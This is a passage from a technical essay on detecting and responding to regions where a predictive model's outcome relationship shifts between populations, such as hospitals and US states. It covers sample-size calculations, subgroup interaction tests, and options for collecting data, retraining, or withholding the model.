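With 50 candidate regions, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.001 and raises z_α to 3.29. The requirement grows to about 768 patients in the region from each hospital, or about 15,400 labeled target patients. It grows slowly as more candidates are added. The 19,900 pairs of conditions in the earlier example are about 400 times as many candidates, but they require about 1,390 patients in the region from each hospital, less than twice as many.

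Alternatively, the analyst can search one half of the data and test a single rule on the other half. The test half then needs 353 patients in the region from each hospital, so the whole target sample needs about 14,100. Testing 28 regions on the full data, with a correction for multiple tests, takes about the same number. An analyst with a shorter list of regions fixed in advance should therefore test them all on the full data, while splitting is better for a longer list. If the analyst can't get more data, splitting the 353 patients from each hospital in half lowers the power from 80% to 51%.

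These figures assume that the search returns the exact region, but the boundary of a learned rule is usually somewhat off. Suppose the rule covers twice as many patients as it should, and the extra ones have an unchanged risk of 0.30. The gap within the rule is then only 5 points, and the test needs about 13,700 labeled target patients instead of 7,060. If the rule covers only half of the true region, the test needs about 14,100, because fewer patients match the rule. If the rule is the right size but half of its patients are outside the true region, the test needs about 27,500.

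### Uneven overlap

Holding the covariates fixed costs power too, because the source records get unequal weights. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is roughly the number of unweighted records that would give an equally precise average. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the actual number of records.

Suppose 10% of the source patients in the region have kidney disease, compared with 50% of the target patients. To match the target, a source patient with kidney disease gets a weight of 5, and one without it gets 0.56. The effective sample size is then 36% of the actual one, so 353 source patients count as 127. If the risk is 10 percentage points higher at the target for both kinds of patient, the power falls from 80% to about 54%. Weighting both hospitals to the shared distribution of Cai and colleagues loses less power.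 The 353 source patients count as 314 and the 353 target patients as 262, which gives a power of about 71%, but the result describes a different mix of patients.

An analyst should compute the effective sample size separately within each region, because a study can have good overlap overall but very little in the region that matters.

### Many covariates

The formula for a fixed region doesn't contain the number of covariates, but weighting and searching both get harder as that number grows. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding a covariate never raises the effective sample size in the population. In their worked example, the populations have d independent normal covariates, and each covariate's mean differs by λ standard deviations. The usable share of the records is

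e^(−dλ²).

If the two populations differ by only 0.3 standard deviations on each covariate, the usable share is 41% with 10 covariates, 7% with 30 and 1% with 50.

Maia Polo and Vicente took ten data sets, added noise covariates to most of them, and created strong covariate shifts. Selecting a few useful covariates before weighting the records made decision trees predict the target better. This often beat weighting on all the covariates, even when that weighting used the true weights, so the main problem was the small effective sample size, not errors in the weights.

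In a comparison of two hospitals, leaving out covariates unrelated to readmission can therefore reduce the amount of data needed. But if an omitted covariate affects readmission and differs between the hospitals, the false gaps that weighting is supposed to remove would return.

Searching for a change of unknown shape is harder still. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) gives the best possible rate for comparing two whole distributions without conditioning. With n records from each population and d variables, the smallest distance that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to

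n^(−2s/(4s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the difference. With s = 2, halving this distance takes about 5 times as many records for one variable, 23 times as many for ten and over 700 times as many for thirty. Comparing conditional distributions is even harder, as Lee and colleagues showed.

### Detecting a region and recovering it

Detecting that some region changed takes less data than recovering its boundary. A test can reject the null hypothesis even if the search has found only part of the region, and Singh and colleagues give this as a reason why SHIFT can work with limited data.

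One simulation compared SHIFT with two kernel tests. The data had ten covariates, and the outcome's dependence on them changed only where the first covariate was below −3.5 or above 3.5. This region contained 7.8% of the data, and the model's overall accuracy dropped by 0.5%. The main text describes 8,000 records per population, but according to the appendix, this comparison used 2,000 because the kernel tests are slow. SHIFT used 20% of the records for the search and 80% for the test, so the region contained about 31 records from each population for the search and 125 for the test.

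| Test | Runs that detected the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 56% | 42% to 70% |
| Kernel test of conditional independence | 26% | 16% to 40% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 6% | 2% to 16% |

The caption lists 25 runs, but rates of 26% and 6% are impossible with that number, and all the rates and intervals are consistent with 50. SHIFT clearly did better than the kernel tests, though it still missed the change in 44% of runs. The design may favor SHIFT, because tree-based models can easily learn a region defined by cutoffs on one covariate.

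Singh and colleagues also report that SHIFT recovered the region with 73.7% accuracy. They don't define accuracy or give an interval for this number. If accuracy means the share of records that SHIFT correctly classified as inside or outside the region, a detector that placed no records in the region would have scored about 92%. The 73.7% is therefore weak evidence that SHIFT found the boundary.

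In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) measure detection and recovery separately. They study a single population and grow trees to find patients whose risk a model predicts badly. In their simulations, the prediction errors depended on two yes/no covariates out of ten and were largest when both were yes. The table shows results from 500 runs with 1,000 records each.

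| Size of the errors | Tree made any split | Tree found at least one of the two covariates | Tree recovered the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | – |
| Small | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Moderate | 36% | 25% | 2% |
| Large | 94% | 92% | 29% |

Even when the tree almost always detected a problem, it recovered the combination less than a third of the time. After splitting on one covariate, a tree has to find the other using only the records in one branch. A search for "over 65 with many visits" has the same difficulty, so it may well return only "many visits".

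Finding the exact cutoff takes more data. To decide whether a rule should start at age 65 or at age 70, an analyst has to find out whether the risk changed for patients aged 65 to 69. If they make up a quarter of the region, a test with 80% power for this group alone takes four times as many labeled patients, or about 28,000.

### Is the change larger inside the region than outside?

A significant change inside a region doesn't show that the change is specific to that region. Suppose the estimated risk rises by 8 points inside the region and by 5 points outside, each with a standard error of 3. The rise inside is significant (p = 0.008) and the rise outside is not (p = 0.10). But the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 4.2 (p = 0.48), so the data are compatible with the same rise everywhere.

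Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers ask whether a treatment works better in one subgroup than in another. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends testing the difference between the two effects directly, with a test of interaction. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used such a test.

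In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) simulated trials in which the treatment effect was the same in both subgroups. Interaction tests wrongly found a difference 5% of the time, as intended. Testing each subgroup separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, usually because only one subgroup showed a significant effect. If a trial has 80% power to detect the overall effect, a test in each half of its patients has about 51% power, so exactly one of the two tests will be significant about 50% of the time.

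Interaction tests can need much larger samples. Let r be the region's share of the patients, and let ρ be the difference between the effects inside and outside, divided by the overall effect. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, detecting the difference with the same power as the overall effect takes

1 / [r(1 − r)ρ²]

times as many patients. For two equal subgroups, the factor is 1 when the difference is twice the overall effect, 4 when it equals the overall effect, and 100 when it is a fifth of it. The simulations of Brookes and colleagues agree with these numbers. Without the larger sample, a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only 29% power for a difference of the same size, as Brookes, Whitely and colleagues found in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004).

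Researchers still overlook this. The protocol *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* calculates that a fertility trial needs 388 patients per arm to detect a rise in success from 40% to 50%. It then states that the planned 860 patients also give enough power to detect a 10-point difference in effect between two groups of patients. By the formula, the power would be only about 30%, even if the two groups were the same size.

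For a small region, the number of patients needed depends on how the risk changed outside it. If the risk rose from 0.30 to 0.40 inside the region and stayed at 0.10 outside, showing that the two changes differ takes about 361 patients in the region from each hospital, barely more than the original 353. If the risk outside also rose, from 0.10 to 0.15, the two changes differ by only 5 points, and the requirement grows to about 1,450 patients in the region, or 29,000 labeled target patients.

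As in the earlier comparison of Massachusetts and Texas, the answer can also depend on the scale. A rise from 0.30 to 0.40 is the same change in log-odds as a rise from 0.10 to about 0.147, but it is about twice as large in probability. The analyst should therefore choose the scale before looking at the outcomes. If a search chose the region, the comparison also needs held-out data.

### What a null result means

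Roy and colleagues list three possible reasons why an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The printed result looks the same in each case. To judge how likely the last explanation is, one can solve the sample-size formula for the gap:

smallest detectable gap = (z_α + z_β) · √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

The table gives the smallest rise from a risk of 0.30 that a test can detect with 80% power.

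| Patients in the region, per hospital | Labeled target patients, if the region is 5% | One region tested | 50 regions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 19 points | 28 points |
| 353 | 7,060 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 5.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |

Singh and colleagues recommend at least 100 records in a subgroup for decent power. In the hospital example, that is enough to detect only very large changes.

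Many real subgroups are too small to detect differences reliably. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares the performance of two clinical models and finds that only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for adequate power. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports that one model seemed to perform better for white patients than for Black or Asian patients, but there were too few Black and Asian patients for the differences to be significant.

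A null result can be good evidence if the study was large enough. According to *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, researchers should first decide how large a difference would matter. If the test had high power to detect that difference, a null result suggests that any real difference is smaller, but with low power it rules out very little.

The same criteria include a warning against calculating power from the *observed* difference, because the result adds no information beyond the p-value. A result exactly at the significance threshold has a calculated power of about 50%, and every non-significant result has less.

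After the data are collected, a confidence interval is more informative than a power calculation, and a narrow one can show that a group is safe. With 100 patients in the region from each hospital, the interval extends about 13 points to either side of the estimated rise, and with 5,000 from each, about 1.8 points.

If a search returns no region, there is no interval to report, and the formula is too optimistic because it assumes that the search would have found the right region. An analyst can instead estimate the power by planting changes in the data and counting how often the whole procedure finds them. For example, in a region with 5% of the target's patients and a risk of 0.30, relabeling a random seventh of the non-readmitted patients as readmitted raises the risk to 0.40. The analyst repeats the search and the test on many such data sets, with different regions and fresh samples of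 records.

Researchers reporting a null result could then write, "We found no region where the risk of readmission rose. In regions with at least 5% of target patients, our procedure detected planted rises of 15 percentage points in 80% of runs and planted rises of 10 percentage points in 45%." These percentages are invented, but a hospital could learn from a statement like this which changes the search could easily have missed.

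## What can be done once a region is found?

An analyst who has confirmed a region can collect more data there, record a variable that explains the change, correct the model or its inputs, or stop using the model for people in the region. The best choice depends on why the model got worse. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong suggests a remedy for each part of Cai and colleagues' decomposition, which compares both populations with their shared distribution.

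| Why the model does worse at the target | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Difficult cases that the source also contains became more common | Reweight the source records |
| The outcome changed at covariate values that both populations share | Collect new data or change the covariates |
| The target has difficult cases that the source lacks | Collect and label examples of these cases |

Reweighting can't correct for a change in the relationship between covariates and outcome. If 30% of the source patients with many emergency visits were readmitted, giving all of them a higher weight still leaves their readmission rate at 30%.

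Some training methods are designed to make a model robust in advance. Distributionally robust optimization, for example, trains a model to do well on the worst population within a chosen set. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, including several of these methods, and found that the ranking varied greatly from one shift to another. In the Puerto Rico case, using labeled target data to choose model settings helped a lot, especially for the robust methods and tree ensembles. An analyst with a few target labels can therefore start by checking which existing model does best on them.

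### Collecting data in the region

Suppose a region contains 5% of a hospital's patients. A random sample of 250 patients then includes about 12 from the region, so an estimate of the region's risk has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If all 250 patients come from the region, the standard error is about 3 points.

Liu and colleagues tried this with the XGBoost rule for Puerto Rico. They trained five kinds of model on the California records, then added either 250 random Puerto Rican records or 250 from the region. The records from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more, and did so again when they repeated the experiment with 100, 200 and 300 records. They call the result preliminary, and they show the accuracies only as bars, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

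The comparison also leaves out the labels needed to find the region. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 labeled records from Puerto Rico, and an analyst with that many could train on all of them. A fair comparison would first train the model on the labels that revealed the region, then test whether the next 250 should come from that region.

The gain may have another explanation. The region contains college-educated women in well-paid occupations, but only 11% of Puerto Ricans earn more than $50,000. Its Puerto Rican records therefore probably include many people for whom the California model wrongly predicts an income above that level. Adding these records may also lower the predictions for people outside the region, which would raise accuracy almost anywhere in Puerto Rico. A useful control would be to add 250 records from a different group for whom the California model often predicts high incomes.

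Adding target records to the training set may also have little effect if the source has many records in the same region. With 1,000 source patients in the region at a risk of 0.30 and 250 target patients at 0.40, a model fitted to the pooled records estimates a risk of 0.32. The analyst has to give the target records more weight or fit a separate correction to get close to 0.40.

### Which labels are worth buying?

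Active learning is the study of which records to label when labels are expensive. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, applies it to tabular foundation models, which learn from many artificial tables in advance and then predict from whatever labeled rows the user supplies, without retraining. One of his methods, EPIC, scores each candidate record by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about the people the model will be used on:

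gain = H(average updated prediction) − average of H(updated prediction).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. The averages are over the candidate's possible labels, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The total score is the average of this gain over the people of interest.

In tests on 20 data sets, Frey started with one labeled row per class and added ten labels at a time, up to 100. Spreading the labels widely worked best for the first few dozen. After that, choosing labels for their effect on the target predictions worked better. EPIC beat the best earlier rule on 15 of the 20. A simpler rule, which finds the people whose predictions are least certain and labels the records most similar to them, did about as well with an eighth of the computation.

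However, Frey drew the candidate records and the test records from the same population. If the relationship has changed, a score based on the model's own probabilities can favor records outside the region where it changed. Suppose the model gives a candidate and a similar patient a risk of 0.50 each, and the candidate's label would move the other patient's prediction to 0.70 or 0.30. The gain is 0.12 bits. If the model instead gives both a risk of 0.05, and the label would move the prediction to 0.20 or 0.042, the gain is only 0.011 bits. EPIC would choose the first label even if the other patient's true risk in the second case had risen to 0.40.

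In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey and Kirsch (2026) consider a deployment population that differs from the one that supplies the labels. They show that standard active learning can fail in this setting, and their strategy improves accuracy across subpopulations. But they study changes in how common the subpopulations are, not changes in the relationship between covariates and outcome within them.

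Watching the covariates is not enough either. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tests a monitor that requests labels when the covariates change. When a harmful change also affected the covariates, the best of three alternatives took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as this monitor, on average, to detect it. But in one test, with a labeling budget of 0.2%, the monitor missed the change in all 500 runs. A monitor that used past labels missed it in 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two missed it in 49. The covariate monitor also requested more than 99% of the labels after a harmless change in the covariates, because its budget had been set using source data.

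For a region of outcome-conditional shift, the analyst has to use outcomes already observed at the target to choose which cases to label next. It also makes sense to keep collecting some labels at random. If every new label comes from the region, the analyst can't detect a change elsewhere or measure how well the updated model works overall.

### Adding a missing variable

If a variable C is missing from the data, the relationship that the analyst sees is an average over its values:

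P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c) · P(C = c | X).

This average can change even if the full relationship doesn't, as with the unrecorded emergency visits in the hospital example. Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 60% of college-educated managers with good English earn more than $50,000, compared with 20% of those without. If 95% of the Californian managers and 30% of the Puerto Rican ones have good English, the overall shares earning more than $50,000 are 58% and 32%. The difference would disappear if English proficiency were recorded and included as a covariate.

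These percentages are invented, but Liu and colleagues had the same idea. Their rule pointed to occupations that typically require good communication skills, and Puerto Rico is mostly Spanish-speaking. They added a census question on English proficiency to the covariates and retrained the models on California data.

| Covariates | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
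| Original nine | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 points |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 points |

The table uses the figures from the first version of their paper. Accuracy in Puerto Rico improved for all 22 algorithms. This remedy also needs no target labels for training, but the analyst needs some to find the region and check the result.

Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where accuracy had dropped by 9.9 points and the decomposition attributed 65% of the drop to an outcome-conditional shift. Adding a missing variable helps only if it affects the outcome and its distribution differs between the populations among people with the same recorded covariates. Language probably doesn't explain why incomes differ between California and South Dakota. The variable must also vary enough in the source population for a model to learn its effect. California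 has many residents with limited English, but a model trained in a state with very few would have few examples to learn from.

Liu and colleagues say they chose English proficiency because they already knew about the difference in language, so someone who had never run the search might have thought of it too. A better test of how much the region helps would be to give analysts unfamiliar populations, show the region to only half of the analysts, and compare the variables the two groups propose.

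The higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the relationship is now the same in both places. Californians with limited English tend to earn less for several reasons, so the new model probably predicts lower incomes for people like them. Most Puerto Ricans earn less than $50,000, so these predictions will often be correct in Puerto Rico, whatever the cause. At 79.7%, the improved model is still almost ten percentage points less accurate than predicting that nobody in Puerto Rico earns more than $50,000. An analyst could check whether English proficiency explains the change by repeating the search with it included and seeing whether the region disappears.

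### When the variable can't be recorded

Sometimes an analyst can get only a rough proxy for the missing variable, such as an expert's impression. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use such proxies when each one costs money. It assumes that only the distribution of the missing variable differs between populations, and that everything else depends on that variable in the same way in every population.

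For example, suppose that patients with the same covariates have either stable or unstable housing, but nobody recorded which. A social worker's assessments let the analyst estimate how common each is. At one source hospital, 10% have unstable housing and the readmission risk is 0.14. At another, 50% have it and the risk is 0.30. The only pair of risks that fits both hospitals is 0.10 with stable housing and 0.50 with unstable housing. If 80% of the target hospital's patients have unstable housing, their predicted risk is 0.42.

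If both source hospitals had the same mix, the equations would have infinitely many solutions. In general, the source populations must differ enough in their mixes of the groups that the stand-in can distinguish. There must be at least as many source populations as such groups, so a single source hospital is never enough. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore choose stand-ins from populations with different mixes. They report smaller prediction errors than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including some based on census records.

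### Correcting the data

A region may also exist because someone processed the data differently. In the hospital readmission case of Singh and colleagues, the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency department encounters differently. This variable was also the most important input to the model, with an importance score of 0.50, compared with 0.23 for hemoglobin, the next highest.

The source sample had 7,468 patients with heart failure, and the target sample had 6,515. The covariate test found a region containing 41.8% of the target's patients, where the model's accuracy had dropped by 15.4%. Correcting the extraction made that test nonsignificant, but Singh and colleagues don't report the new accuracy or say whether the outcome test also changed.

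In an appendix, they also give a medical explanation for the drop among patients with many emergency encounters, which is that patients of a safety-net hospital use emergency departments for different reasons. This may well be true, but an analyst who accepted it without checking the extraction might have retrained the model and left the data error in place. Checking how each hospital produced its covariates takes little work compared with collecting thousands of labels, so it should come before any change to the model.

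### Correcting the model only in the region

If the data are right, why not retrain the model for everyone? The reason is that new estimates from a small target sample are noisy. Suppose the old model correctly predicts the source risk for some group, and the target risk p differs from it by d. The old prediction has a squared error of d², and a new estimate from n target patients has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Replacing the old prediction therefore helps if

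n > p(1 − p)/d².

If the risk rose from 0.30 to 0.40, 24 target patients are enough for a new estimate to match the old one's accuracy on average. If the risk rose to only 0.32, about 540 are needed. If it didn't change, the new estimate is worse on average at any sample size. A targeted update is meant to improve accuracy where the risk changed substantially without reducing it where the risk stayed the same.

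Singh and colleagues tested such an update on a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained it on census data from Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. SHIFT's outcome test found a region with 50.6% of the Louisiana records, where accuracy had dropped by 19.4%. The people in this region were unemployed or had parents who were not in the labor force. SHIFT also flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation.

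For the targeted update, Singh and colleagues fitted a small model to 2,000 Louisiana records, with the original prediction and the demographic variables as inputs. They used it only in the region and kept the original model elsewhere. They compared this with retraining on all variables for everyone, and with an update for everyone based on employment variables, which a competing method had flagged. The table shows each model's AUC (×100), with 95% intervals, on another 2,440 Louisiana records.

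| Model | Everyone | Region where the original model got worse | Region where full retraining did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | Not reported |
| Full retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Employment update | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | Not reported |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

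The targeted update was clearly better than doing nothing, both overall and in the region. Its advantage over full retraining is less certain because the overall intervals overlap. Singh and colleagues don't report an interval for the difference, which could be much narrower because all the models were scored on the same people.

The targeted update and full retraining did almost equally well inside the region. The targeted update's overall advantage must therefore come mostly from people outside the region, or from how the model ranks people inside it against people outside it. This fits the argument for leaving good predictions unchanged.

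The striking results in the last column are weaker evidence because Singh and colleagues chose the region by using SHIFT again to find where full retraining had made the predictions worse. The interval for the targeted update in that region runs from 46.8 to 83.6, which suggests that few people were in it. They did the same for the employment update, and the difference was small, 63.7 compared with 65.0 for the targeted update. They report no similar search for regions where the targeted update did harm. Any such region would have to be inside the detected half of the population, since the predictions outside it stayed the same.

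The targeted update applies to fewer people than full retraining does, and it builds on the original prediction instead of starting again from 2,000 records. Comparing it with the same demographic correction applied to everyone would show whether targeting the region made the difference. With many more Louisiana records, full retraining would probably perform as well.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the level of the predictions is right. In these data, 19.9% of people in Nebraska have public insurance, compared with 40.4% in Louisiana. A model with a good AUC could still predict probabilities that are far too low for most people in Louisiana.

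### How large should the correction be?

With very few target records, an analyst can limit the update to a single number. The correction model of Lyu and colleagues adds terms to the source model's log-odds, and one of these terms can equal 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

log-odds of the risk at the target = h(x) + δ · 1{x in the region}.

In the hospital example, δ is about 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.08 when the region contains 600 target patients. The analyst should estimate δ from records not used in the search, because reusing the search records usually makes the correction too large.

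This kind of correction makes predictions jump at the edge of the region. If the rule starts at age 65, a 65-year-old's predicted risk may be 10 points higher than an otherwise identical 64-year-old's. The search rarely locates the boundary precisely enough to justify this jump, and a hospital that offers extra care above a certain risk could treat the two patients differently. Increasing the correction gradually from age 60 to 70 would avoid the jump, but the correction would match the rule less exactly.

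### Withholding the model in the region

The remaining option is to stop using the model for people in the region. The model can abstain (give no prediction), and the hospital can refer these patients to a doctor who decides without it. The developer can also narrow the model's stated scope, for example by warning that it is unreliable for patients over 65 with many emergency visits. Liu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues tested new data, new variables and updates, but they did not test withholding predictions.

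A common form of abstention withholds a prediction when the model's confidence is low. This can fail badly after an outcome-conditional shift, because the model learned its confidence from the source population. Suppose a model predicts a readmission risk of 0.10 for one group and 0.45 for another, and the first group's true risk rises to 0.40. The model still assigns a 90% probability that a patient in the first group won't be readmitted. A rule based on confidence would withhold predictions for the second group, where they are still correct, and keep the wrong predictions for the first. A rule based on the discovered region would withhold predictions for the first group instead.

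Referring patients in the region to doctors helps only if the doctors make fewer errors than the model. Suppose the region contains 500 patients a year with a risk of 0.40, and the model predicts "no" for all of them. It is wrong for 200. If doctors would be wrong for 150, referral avoids 50 errors and requires 500 reviews, or ten reviews per error avoided. Doctors who learned from the same kind of patients as the model may make just as many errors as it does.

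The hospital also has to count the errors made for referred patients. If the model's error rate is 40% in a region with 5% of patients and 10% elsewhere, its overall error rate is 11.5%. Withholding the model in that region lowers its reported error rate to 10%, even if nobody receives a better decision.

A restriction must use only information available when the model makes its prediction. This excludes the sub-populations of Ji and colleagues, which depend on the outcome. A short rule has a practical advantage over a black-box detector because a nurse can check it and a developer can print it in the instructions. But the rule may cover people for whom the model still works and miss others for whom it doesn't.

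A restriction can also be hard to lift later if it prevents outcomes from being observed. A bank that refuses loans to everyone in the region never finds out who would have repaid, so it would have to approve some of these loans to learn whether the relationship still differs there. Namkoong describes the same problem for recommendation systems, which collect outcomes only for the items they recommend. A hospital, however, still learns whether referred patients are readmitted, so it can test the model on them without showing anyone its predictions.

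### Who bears the cost?

A discovered region often coincides with a demographic group, and each response then places a burden on that group. Both rules for Puerto Rico apply only to women, and the region in Louisiana consists largely of people without work.

- **Collecting data** means asking its members for more personal information. Liu and colleagues warn of privacy problems and of "predatory inclusion", in which a group gains access to a service on harmful terms.
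- **Adding a variable** can affect people outside the target population. The model with English proficiency probably predicts lower incomes for Californians with limited English too, although its accuracy in California rose by only 0.1 points. If a lender used it, they could lose loans because of a change meant to help in Puerto Rico.
- **Correcting the model** may require sensitive covariates. The demographic variables in the Louisiana update include sex, race, ancestry and citizenship.
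- **Withholding the model** denies the group whatever benefit it provides. If a hospital uses the model to choose patients for extra follow-up care, people in the region may get less of that care unless a doctor selects them in some other way.

Doing nothing also harms the group, since its members keep receiving wrong predictions. A response should be judged by whether it improves the decisions made about them, which an average over the whole population can't show. An analyst should measure false alarms and missed cases separately inside the region, before and after the response.

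Small groups are also at a disadvantage because a test often can neither flag them nor certify that the model is safe for them. If a hospital used the model only for certified groups, it would withhold it mostly from minorities, even if the model worked equally well for them. If it instead withheld the model only from flagged groups, most of the undetected errors would affect the same minorities. Only collecting more data from these groups would solve both problems.

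### Acting on a false region

If the relationship did not really change in the region, the harm depends on what is done about the finding. In the earlier example with 50 groups of 100 patients per hospital and no real change, the largest measured increase in risk averaged 15 percentage points. An analyst who used that increase as a correction would raise a prediction from 0.30, which was correct, to 0.45. If the hospital has limited places for follow-up care, these patients would then take places from others whose true risk is 0.42.

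Withholding the model from a false region takes away correct predictions and adds work for doctors. If 500 patients are referred and the model's risk is still 0.30, the model would have been wrong for 150 of them, the same number as the doctors in the referral example. The hospital would pay for 500 reviews without reducing the number of errors. It might not notice the mistake unless it kept recording what the model would have predicted.

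Collecting data is safer than correcting or restricting the model because the new labels also test whether the relationship differs in the region. If they show no difference, the hospital has paid for the labels but hasn't changed anyone's care. Collecting data first therefore makes sense when a wrong prediction does little harm. If a wrong prediction could lead to a serious injury, the hospital may reasonably refer patients in a suspected region to a doctor right away, and use the new labels to decide whether to continue.
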